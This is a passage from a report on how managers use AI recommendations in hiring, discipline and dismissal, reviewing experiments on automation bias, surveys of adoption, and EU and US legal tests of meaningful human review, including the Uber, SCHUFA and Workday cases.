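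A firm could also change what it holds managers accountable for. The researchers had no data on pay, but a manager at the test company told them that recruiters always had targets for filling posts, such as 20 new employees by 1 March. Many also had targets for short-term tenure or for the number of interviews they held. A recruiter who is two people short in late February has good reason to hire a yellow applicant who can start on Monday, even if she expects a green one to stay longer. This choice would count as bias in the model, although she has made no mistake and has no prejudice. Recruiters also rarely supervise the people they hire, so someone else deals with the vacancy when those people leave.

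If targets cause many of the exceptions, holding managers accountable for how long their hires stay might work better than requiring them to follow the test. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out and tying pay more closely to performance. They could not test whether either would reduce bad exceptions, because they did not know which managers had which targets.

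### What tenure leaves out

Judging hires by tenure favours the test, because the company that designed it was mainly trying to predict who would leave. Managers might have chosen people who left sooner but did better work while they were there.

Six of the firms recorded how many tasks employees completed per hour, which averaged about 8.4. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, a difference that could be chance. The estimate is precise enough to make a gain of more than about 0.08 tasks per hour unlikely, so managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter tenure in exchange for faster work. But the figures cover only about a quarter of all hires, and they do not show whether the people hired as exceptions made fewer errors or were kinder to customers.

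Managers may also have valued something that tenure and output don't measure. The researchers had no data on applicants' race, sex or age, so they could not tell whether managers used exceptions to exclude some groups or to hire people whom the test tended to score badly. An employer might accept slightly shorter tenure for a more diverse workforce, and it would then be wrong to treat the manager's preference as bias, as the model does.

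The type of job limits the conclusions more seriously. These employees worked alone on simple tasks, so a manager had little reason to consider whether an applicant would work well with colleagues. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' private information to be more useful in complex jobs. They cite research on scientific grants in which expert reviewers recognised strengths in proposals that applicants' CVs and other measurable facts did not predict. The insurance company could reasonably give its managers less freedom to overrule the test when they hire call handlers than when they appoint the call handlers' team leader.

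### AI interviews and human decisions

With the job test, the manager still held the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied hiring in which an AI held the interview and a human recruiter made the decision. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two.

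The AI interviewed applicants by telephone, told them at once that it was an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results, scored the interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to make an offer.

In a survey, 48 per cent of the firm's recruiters predicted that people interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay in the job, and 13 per cent predicted that they would be more likely to stay. The table shows the actual results as shares of everyone assigned to each type of interview.

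| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Offers therefore rose by 12 per cent and one-month retention by 17 per cent. Recruiters do not seem to have lowered their standards to do this, because among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 per cent of those the AI interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 57 per cent of the others. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version that the productivity of those hired did not decline. However, one month is a short time, even in an industry with high turnover. After the experiment, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

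Recruiters scored AI-led interviews slightly higher than their own, at 2.01 on average compared with 1.90, but relied on those scores less. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points when the recruiter had held the interview, but by only 4.4 points when the AI had. For the language test, the same increase in score raised the chance of an offer by 10.8 points after a recruiter-led interview and 13.6 points after an AI-led one. Both shifts shrink but remain after adjusting for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs.

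This could be algorithm aversion, or it could be sensible. A recruiter who has talked to an applicant may know things that a recording does not convey, and her score then deserves more weight. The shift was strongest among recruiters who considered interviews more important than tests, which suggests that they missed talking to applicants themselves. The experiment did not vary how much weight recruiters gave each score, so we cannot tell from it whether they would have hired better people by trusting the AI interviews more.

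The gain probably came from the interviews themselves. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, and its interviews contained more of the kind of conversation that preceded offers in human-led interviews. But a fluent conversation is not always informative, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that it can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. This is less of a concern for jobs that mostly involve talking to customers.

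Human interviewers also ended many more interviews early because an applicant failed to meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. Some of the extra offers may therefore have gone to people whom a human would have turned away partway through. If so, part of the benefit came from postponing the recruiter's decision until she had all the information. However, recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not held. Among people eventually hired remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days without it.

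PSG's recruiters could not override the AI, because it never recommended anyone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines gender bias at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where overrides are easier to see. An AI recommends candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and a recruiter can reject its recommendations, add candidates through her own search or skip the recommendations entirely. Comparing these stages shows more than a list of hires would, because a recruiter may accept every recommended candidate and still change the balance of men and women by adding others.

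Recruiters at Jobindex decide for each vacancy whether to look at the AI's recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult they expect the search to be. If they skip the AI mainly when a post is hard to fill, their manual searches will look worse than they are.

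## Decisions to promote, discipline or dismiss staff

Managers usually know the staff they promote, discipline or dismiss, whereas the recruiters at Jobindex choose among people they have never worked with. After watching someone work for months or years, a manager may know things that no software has recorded, but may also have a favourite or a grudge. Managers who dismiss someone can see the harm it does. They normally have to break the news themselves and then work with the remaining colleagues.

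A manager who knows the employee has reason to override an AI recommendation, but if she dreads the conversation, she also has reason to let the system decide. She will also learn less from a mistaken dismissal than from a bad promotion, because everyone can see a promoted employee struggle but nobody can see how a dismissed one would have done. Some companies already rely on software for these decisions. Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022), in *Fired by an algorithm?*, cite Xsolla, which dismissed 150 employees on the recommendation of a performance evaluation system.

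### Would people rather delegate dismissals?

*Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether people are more willing to leave dismissals than promotions to an algorithm. The 288 participants, young professionals and graduate students in Germany, completed an online experiment in 2018. Each imagined being the chief information officer of a large company and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants.

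The researchers varied two things independently, in a 2 by 2 design. Some respondents read that the company would promote engineers who scored above an undisclosed threshold, and others that it would dismiss those who scored below one. Some in each group also had ten practice rounds, in which they saw the algorithm's predictions next to the engineers' true scores. Before the ten predictions that counted towards a prize draw, all respondents chose whether to make their own or use the algorithm's.

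The algorithm was about as accurate as the respondents. Its predictions missed the true score by an average of 20.0 points, compared with 20.7 for theirs. The table shows the share of each group that delegated to the algorithm. The figures for untested promotions and tested dismissals were calculated from the published totals.

| | Promotions | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Had not tested the algorithm | 29% | 32% |
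| Had tested the algorithm | 10% | 18% |

Overall, 23 per cent of respondents delegated. They delegated dismissals slightly more often than promotions (25.0 per cent compared with 20.6), but the difference could easily be chance. With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for respondents' confidence in the algorithm and in human forecasts, they estimated that respondents delegated dismissals less often than promotions, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

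Testing the algorithm had a larger effect, cutting delegation from 30 to 15 per cent. Respondents who had watched the algorithm make mistakes thought it less accurate, although their own mistakes would have been about as large. The fall in delegation was statistically significant for promotions but not for dismissals. This does not show that testing matters more for promotions, because the two falls did not differ significantly. Dropouts may also have contributed to the fall. Only half of the 574 people the researchers reached finished the experiment, and the practice rounds made it longer. If impatient people were more likely both to quit and to delegate, the tested groups would have lost some of their delegators.

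In *Blame the machine?*, respondents who had more confidence in the algorithm than in human forecasts were the most likely to delegate dismissals. Among those who had not tested the algorithm, 68.4 per cent delegated dismissals and 48.0 per cent delegated promotions. Among those who had tested it, the shares were 46.7 and 23.1 per cent. But judging by the percentages, these groups had only 13 to 25 people each. The researchers also asked about confidence after respondents had chosen, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice.

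Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighs the wish to avoid blame, but their experiment gave respondents little blame to avoid. Respondents scored imaginary engineers without knowing the threshold for dismissal, so they did not directly decide to dismiss anyone, and they did not have to tell anyone the result. Most refused to use the algorithm, but it was only as good as they were. Refusing it therefore barely reduced their accuracy, and a mild preference for doing the task themselves would have been enough to make them refuse. A stronger test would make participants explain each dismissal face to face to an actor playing the employee.

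### Keeping the final say

Managers are also wary of AI in personnel decisions when someone else would use it. *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?* (Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,025 participants in total, that varied the business area in which a company would use AI and what the AI would do. Managers saw more risk of negative consequences from AI in human resources than in finance or marketing, and were less willing to invest in it there. *AI adoption in public administration* reports that public-sector managers and employees are similarly sceptical of AI for internal management.

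The results also suggest that managers are less accepting when an AI carries out decisions without prior human control. They may therefore accept a system that recommends dismissals but reject one that dismisses people. European Union rules make a similar distinction for workers on digital platforms by forbidding dismissal based on an algorithm's decision (Euronews, 2025).

Gieselmann and colleagues measured perceived risk and willingness to invest, not what managers do with a recommendation. A manager may insist on the final say and then approve whatever the system proposes, which would leave her with only formal authority.

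The disciplinary experiment by Bartosiak and Modlinski gives some reason to worry about this. They asked 76 final-year students of HR management to choose a penalty for each of five imaginary employees from a five-point scale: 0 (no consequence), 1 (verbal counselling), 2 (written warning), 3 (suspension and an improvement plan) or 4 (dismissal). Forty-five of the students saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI trained on more than 1,000 real cases, which they could accept or reject. The other 31 decided without advice. Six HR professionals had judged the same cases beforehand.

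| Case | HR professionals | AI | Students without AI (average) | Students with AI (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| Racism, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Sexual harassment, alleged but not confirmed | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 |

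Students who saw the AI's recommendations were harsher in every case. They were also faster, taking 104 seconds on average over all five cases, compared with 133 seconds for students who did not see them.

In the theft and harassment cases, AI advice brought the students' average closer to the professionals' judgement. That may be an improvement in the theft case, but the average is misleading in the harassment case, because at least half of the students with AI advice chose to dismiss a man who was still under investigation, which the professionals had not recommended.

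The experiment can't show that people defer to AI in particular, since nobody received the same advice from a human. Students who rejected a recommendation had to enter a penalty of their own, so accepting was less work. The AI version of the app used the first person and the other version did not, which may have made its advice more persuasive. None of the students would have to defend a penalty or face the person who received it.

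The German respondents mostly refused to delegate, whereas these students moved towards the AI's advice. The German respondents had to hand over all ten predictions at once, while the students could judge each penalty separately and still feel that they were deciding. People who would not let a system dismiss staff may therefore still follow its recommendations when they decide each case themselves.

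### How employees respond to the decision

A company usually has no further contact with applicants it rejects, but an employee who misses a promotion still works there and can complain, work less hard or resign. Whether a manager benefits from citing the AI system as the reason for the decision therefore depends partly on what the employee thinks of decisions by AI.

Chao and Choi found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily from an AI. In the six experiments of *For me or against me?*, 2,794 participants imagined a dispute at work in which a bonus or promotion was at stake. For example, a colleague had taken credit for their work, or they had caused an accident. They then learned that a human manager or an AI had decided for or against them. Participants considered a favourable decision fair whether it came from a manager or an AI. They considered an unfavourable decision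 fairer when it came from an AI, mainly because they thought AI was less emotional. They were also less inclined to appeal against it. When the researchers reminded them that AI can be biased, the AI's advantage shrank or disappeared.

Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, found a more hostile reaction when they studied "organisational dehumanisation", the feeling that an employer treats a person as a mere component. According to CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?*, nearly 700 people in three online experiments imagined that either an AI or a human manager was deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance. Those who imagined the AI felt more dehumanised and less committed to the company, and were more inclined to leave or to retaliate, for instance by warning others not to work there.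 The reaction was stronger in companies with a collaborative culture, where staff expect managers to treat them as individuals.

Both sets of findings can be right. Someone in a dispute with a colleague may fear that the manager has a favourite and will value an impartial judge, whereas someone hoping for promotion wants the company to notice what is special about their work. An employee could also consider an AI's decision impartial and still resent being treated as a number. None of the experiments tested these explanations against each other.

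In other studies, AI also does relatively better with bad news than with good, but people do not prefer it for bad news. Maasland and Weißmüller cite a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues in which people thought algorithms less fair than humans for both promotions and layoffs, though the gap was smaller for layoffs. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports a similar pattern among consumers in eleven studies, contrary to managers' predictions. Consumers were less pleased with a favourable decision when an algorithm rather than a human had made it, because they found it harder to credit the result to themselves, and the difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions.

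### What a manager gains by pointing to the system

The earlier model of blame included only the manager's superiors. Employees' reactions can also harm or benefit her, as another example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the insurance manager has to dismiss one of her nine call handlers. If she says that the decision was hers, there is a 40 per cent chance that the dismissed handler will make a formal complaint, which would mean a loss of 20 for her. If she says that the system decided, the chance falls to 25 per cent, which reduces her expected loss by 0.15 × 20 = 3.

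But the other eight handlers now wonder whether the system will select them next. If each becomes 2 percentage points more likely to leave, and each departure also costs her 20, her expected loss is 8 × 0.02 × 20 = 3.2. She would have done slightly better to take responsibility. In a team of four, only three handlers would remain, so the loss would be 1.2 and she would gain by pointing to the system. If her staff then read about a biased AI tool, she could lose the saving on complaints and still bear the cost of departures.

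The experiments do not show how large these effects are in practice, because participants only imagined the decisions. A person who has really lost his income has much more reason to complain, whoever made the decision. He may also blame the manager who delivers the news, even if the manager did not make the decision. Maasland and Weißmüller cite experiments in which people blamed whoever carried out an unpopular decision rather than the person responsible for it.

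If employees value praise more when it comes from a person, a manager also has an incentive to present promotions as her own choice and dismissals as the system's, even if she followed the AI's ranking in both cases. What she tells her staff would then be poor evidence of how much she relies on AI.

A dismissed employee may also accept the excuse that the AI was to blame, even if the manager's superiors would not. In the forecasting experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, managers did not seem to expect their superiors to accept an AI as a scapegoat. An employee who accepts the excuse is less likely to appeal, so the manager's director may never hear that anything went wrong. Complaints are one way employees hold managers to account, so a system that makes bad news seem fairer can leave more mistakes undiscovered. Chao and Choi warn employers not to use this effect to make people accept unfair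 outcomes, and recommend formal appeals and human review.

Most of this research compares decisions made by AI with decisions made by humans. In many companies, AI recommends and a manager decides, and employees may react differently to that arrangement. Sungwoo Choi, one of the researchers on dehumanisation, told CUHK Business School that the effect should be much weaker if AI only assists.

### How often do managers let AI decide?

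*Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a 2025 poll commissioned by Resume Builder, which offers résumé-writing tools, suggests that one in five managers who use AI to manage people often let it make decisions without human input. This figure is often repeated.

The polling platform Pollfish surveyed 1,342 full-time managers in the United States online. All had direct reports, a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree (normally two years of college). Sixty-five per cent of the managers used AI at work, and 94 per cent of those, or about 61 per cent of the whole sample, used it for decisions about their direct reports.

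Most of the striking percentages refer only to this 61 per cent. Of these managers, 77 per cent used AI to determine promotions and 64 per cent to determine dismissals, or about 47 and 39 per cent of all managers polled. Five per cent of the same group let AI make decisions without human input "all the time" and 16 per cent did so "often", which together is about 13 per cent of all managers polled.

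These percentages can lose their qualifications when other people repeat them. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* gives the 94 per cent without saying that it excludes managers who do not use AI. It also reports that one in five let AI make final decisions, but leaves out the words "often" and "all the time". Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers, is more careful and begins with "If a recent survey is to be believed".

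The answers are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the managers said they would step in if they disagreed with an AI recommendation, but they could disagree only with recommendations they had looked at. Some may have meant that they usually accept the output unchanged. Others may have counted asking a chatbot to draft a dismissal letter as using AI to determine a dismissal.

More than half of the managers who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT, and most of the others on Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini. General-purpose chatbots such as these can give different advice on the same case. INSEAD Knowledge describes a test in which eight AI models advised on a colleague who showed signs of impairment in a safety-critical or otherwise responsible job. Mistral's model never recommended a formal report in its standard mode, even when patients or passengers might be in danger, while Gemini moved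 quickly towards formal intervention as the risk increased. Two managers in the same company who followed the advice of different chatbots could therefore treat similar employees very differently.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected more representative data. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), it surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked whether their firms had any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firms had at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

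These rates are high because the definition is broad enough to include software that allocates shifts and software that does not use AI. Tools for consequential decisions were much less common. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of firms had tools to reward good performance and only 14 per cent had tools to sanction poor performance. Firms therefore do not seem especially keen to leave unpleasant decisions to software, although the OECD notes that regulation and staff attitudes may also explain low adoption. A study for the European Parliament, EPRS (2025), finds that most algorithmic management assists managers rather than deciding for them.

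The OECD figures and the Resume Builder poll could both be accurate, because the OECD asked what software firms provide, which could miss a manager who pastes performance notes into ChatGPT on her own initiative. Among managers who used such software, 28 per cent reported unclear accountability for a wrong decision, the most common concern. Neither survey measured how often managers follow a recommendation to promote or dismiss someone. A better survey would ask managers what the system recommended in their most recent decision of this kind, what they did and whether anyone asked them to explain it.

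## The legal test for human review of personnel decisions

European Union data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own. A worker who loses a job on a computer's recommendation can therefore ask a court to examine what the manager did before approving the recommendation, and the outcome may depend on whether a person really reviewed the case. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought such claims in Amsterdam and won most of them on appeal in 2023.

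### Decisions based solely on automation

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), the article's main rule applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing of data and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A dismissal plainly has such effects. The article allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

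The word "solely" in Article 22 makes it unclear whether the rule applies when an employer's software recommends and its managers decide. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* notes that the article arguably does not cover a bank employee who refuses a loan because an algorithm recommended refusing it. On that reading, a company could avoid the rule by having a manager sign off on the software's recommendation. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this in their guidance. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

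The problem extends beyond the GDPR. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and found that 20 prohibit or restrict "solely" automated decisions. Each of these 20 policies needs a way to tell when a person's part in a decision is large enough that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

### What Uber's fraud team did

Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts, and their income from the app, over alleged fraud. Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules. In later proceedings, Uber explained that one rule had flagged a driver by comparing the rides for which he had received a cancellation fee with the rides he had completed. He had received a disproportionate number of fees in a short period. He might have been provoking cancellations to collect the fees, or he might have worked in a place where passengers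 often changed their minds, and it would be hard to tell which without asking him.

Uber said that its staff investigated every flag before closing an account. Two members of a risk team had to agree, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

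The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown the staff's part to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases for the drivers, quotes this passage in its statement *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). The team worked remotely in Kraków, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its members had. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, the court had no examples of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and then closing or restoring the account on the basis of that conversation.

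The court found that Uber had broken Article 22 for three of the four, but not the fourth. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The interview is better evidence of review than the second signature, because a driver can supply a fact that the software does not have. A second reviewer who sees the same flag and the same data may well make the same mistake. Crews in the flight simulation showed as much automation bias as people working alone. But an interview can be a formality if the interviewer has already decided, and two employees who study a driver's trip records closely may check the decision more thoroughly than one who talks to the driver briefly.

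The court also ruled against Uber because the company failed to show what the team in Kraków had done. It did not establish that the team had approved flags without looking at them. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber still maintained afterwards that the decisions were based on human review. An employer whose managers review cases carefully but keep no records could lose for the same reason.

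An employer that shows a decision was not fully automated can also avoid other duties. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the Court of Appeal limited that right to fully automated decisions. The three drivers therefore won a right to an explanation that the interviewed driver did not. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even where a person takes the final decision, and points out that the Austrian regulator had granted such a request in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a worker whose manager listened to him for ten minutes and then followed the software may learn less about the software than a worker who got no hearing.

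### Small decisions and large effects

The other two rulings, issued on the same day, concerned drivers who wanted to know how Uber and Ola used their data. Some of the systems set fares and allocated rides rather than dismissing drivers. Ola's systems also gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile that influenced which work they received.

In 2021 the District Court had found that most of Ola's systems did not affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. The exception was an automated system of penalties and deductions for rides that Ola considered invalid (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Court of Appeal went further, reasoning that Uber's pricing system applied to every passenger a driver carried, so a series of small decisions determined the driver's income. Both companies had to reveal which factors their systems used and roughly how much weight each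 had.

That reasoning matters for operational decisions, which companies are most likely to automate because each one seems minor. No manager could usefully review every fare. If the fares together significantly affect a driver, a company that wants to rely on human review would need someone to examine the pattern, for example by checking whether the system consistently gives certain drivers poorly paid work.

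After the drivers won, the District Court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the order to explain its deactivations, and the company had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU.

In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty in August 2026, fining Uber €824.99 million after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, attributes the fine to a complete absence of human intervention. The Dutch authority objected to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. A suspension can therefore count as a decision in its own right, even if a person reviews the case before making it permanent.

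Uber said it would appeal. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says suspensions were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator had to decide whether anyone was involved at all, which is an easier question than the one before the Court of Appeal, whether the people involved had done enough.

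### When a score is itself the decision

Uber both flagged its drivers and closed their accounts. Often one company produces a score and another acts on it, and the first can then say that it does not make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument in December 2023. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor.

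The law firm TLT explains that the CJEU wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not because it did not know how the scoring worked. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

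Under the ruling, the legal status of a score depends on what its recipient does with it. Suppose the insurance company and a bank buy the same HR software, which scores every applicant from 0 to 100. The bank's managers reject almost everyone below 60 without opening the file. The insurer's managers read each file and often interview applicants who scored 50. The vendor may be making automated decisions about the bank's applicants but not about the insurer's. It would need to know how its customers use the scores to know whether it is breaking the law.

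The CJEU relied on the German court's description of the banks' behaviour and set no percentage for what counts as "strongly". A rate of agreement would be a poor test anyway, because if the software were very accurate, the insurer's careful managers might also reject nearly everyone who scored below 60.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it states when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could then use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal can become law. The proposed text would keep the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide when human involvement is real.

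### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the people who oversee them, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers individual decisions about people. The Act classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit staff, to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor their performance. Some of these systems are exempt because they do not materially influence decisions, but any that profile people are always high-risk.

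Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse what it proposes. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions as a particular concern for systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

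These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide limit on how employers use such recommendations outside platform work.

An employer could meet the AI Act's requirements without any real review. The insurance manager might attend a course on automation bias, receive full authority to reject the ranking and then sign it unread for a year. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, in light of the SCHUFA ruling, that compliance with Articles 14 and 26 does not rule out an automated decision under Article 22, even if the people responsible know about automation bias. The HR dashboard experiment also gives some reason to doubt the effect of awareness, since telling participants that they were responsible did not make them check significantly more.

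The AI Act partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified when the Act was still a draft. The final version, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain harmful decisions, including those a person makes based on the system's output. A worker would therefore no longer be denied an explanation because a manager was involved, at least for high-risk systems.

### The United States

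The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, and its rules differ by state and city. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion but not for dismissal. An employer must commission an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The law applies only if the tool replaces a person's discretion or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. As with SCHUFA scores, whether the law covers the software depends on how managers use it. But here the employer makes that assessment first, and can decide that its managers rely on the tool too little for the law to apply.

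*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have concluded that the law did not apply because their managers kept enough discretion. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a failure to comply, so the researchers could not calculate a compliance rate. The audits also examine how the tool treats different groups, so they don't show whether managers correct its recommendations.

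American discrimination law depends less on who made the final decision. In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley claims that screening software from Workday, a large HR software company, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying in the middle of the night. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that, on Mobley's account, the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

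In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they show that a vendor may face a discrimination claim over its software's recommendations, even if an employer could have decided otherwise. Under this approach, an employer would gain little by adding a nominal reviewer, because approving a discriminatory shortlist does not change its effect on applicants.

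California has moved closer to the European approach with its September 2026 law against dismissals decided by AI alone. Any such ban depends on what "alone" means, just as Article 22 depends on "solely". The state's privacy regulator gives one definition of human involvement in separate rules, which apply to employers' existing systems from January 2027. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A court could check the first requirement from a training record and the third from a job description. The second is harder to prove because it concerns what the manager did in the particular case.

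### Telling review from a signature

Employers that want to prove they review recommendations could cite how often their managers reject them. A Polish system for profiling unemployed people illustrates both the value and the limits of such evidence. From 2014, software sorted people who registered at job centres into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures reported by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The government later abandoned the system.

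That rate, about 58 changes in every 10,000 cases, looks like approval by habit, but careful clerks could also make this few changes if the software were almost never wrong. The table shows the largest share of the software's mistakes that the clerks could have corrected, generously assuming that every change they made was right.

| Wrong profiles per 10,000 people (assumed) | Largest share the clerks could have corrected |
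|---|---|
| 58 | 100% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 500 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, but the software assigned them from the answers to a short questionnaire, and such a method is unlikely to be right more than 99% of the time. The clerks therefore probably missed most of its mistakes.

The clerks had the authority to change a profile, which is what the European guidance and the AI Act ask for. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, wrote for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that the clerks lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but little real authority. A court should therefore ask both whether the rules allowed employees to reject recommendations and what happened to those who did. If supervisors questioned every rejection and no approvals, the clerks had good reason to approve.

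A target for overrides would not solve the problem. If the insurer knew that courts expected managers to reject 5 per cent of recommendations, it could tell its managers to do so, and they could meet the target by rejecting one in 20 at random. Some of these rejections would harm people whom the software had judged correctly.

Time records are more useful for disproving review than for proving it. A manager who approved a dismissal 40 seconds after opening a 30-page file can't have read the file, but leaving it open for an hour doesn't prove that the manager read it. Team averages can also mislead, because a reviewer should spend longer on a disputed accusation of fraud than on a case where the driver has admitted it.

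The content of the review is better evidence. A manager could record which facts she checked outside the system, what the employee said in response and what would have changed her mind. She should do this before she decides, since reasons written afterwards tend to defend the decision, and she should do it for approvals as well as rejections. The case of the Uber driver who was interviewed fits this approach, because Uber sought information from him before closing his account. But once employers know which records satisfy a court, they can produce them routinely, which is the risk that Patil and colleagues saw in process accountability.

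An employer could test its reviewers by slipping invented cases with known errors into their work. Suppose a member of a fraud team receives five flags that the available records clearly contradict. A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors has only a one in 32 chance of missing all five, so someone who approves all five is probably not checking. The employer would have to stop the invented cases before they affected anyone. Reviewers who knew about the test might also be more careful, which would be useful.

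This would work for a team like Uber's in Kraków, whose members did not know the drivers. It would be much harder with a line manager who knows her nine call handlers by name and would notice an invented tenth. Her employer could instead ask a colleague who does not know the staff and has not seen the recommendations to judge a sample of the same files, and then compare the two sets of decisions. Where they differ, the manager may still be right, because she may know something that is not in the files, but she would have to say what it was.

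## Workers whose use of AI advice is judged by a superior

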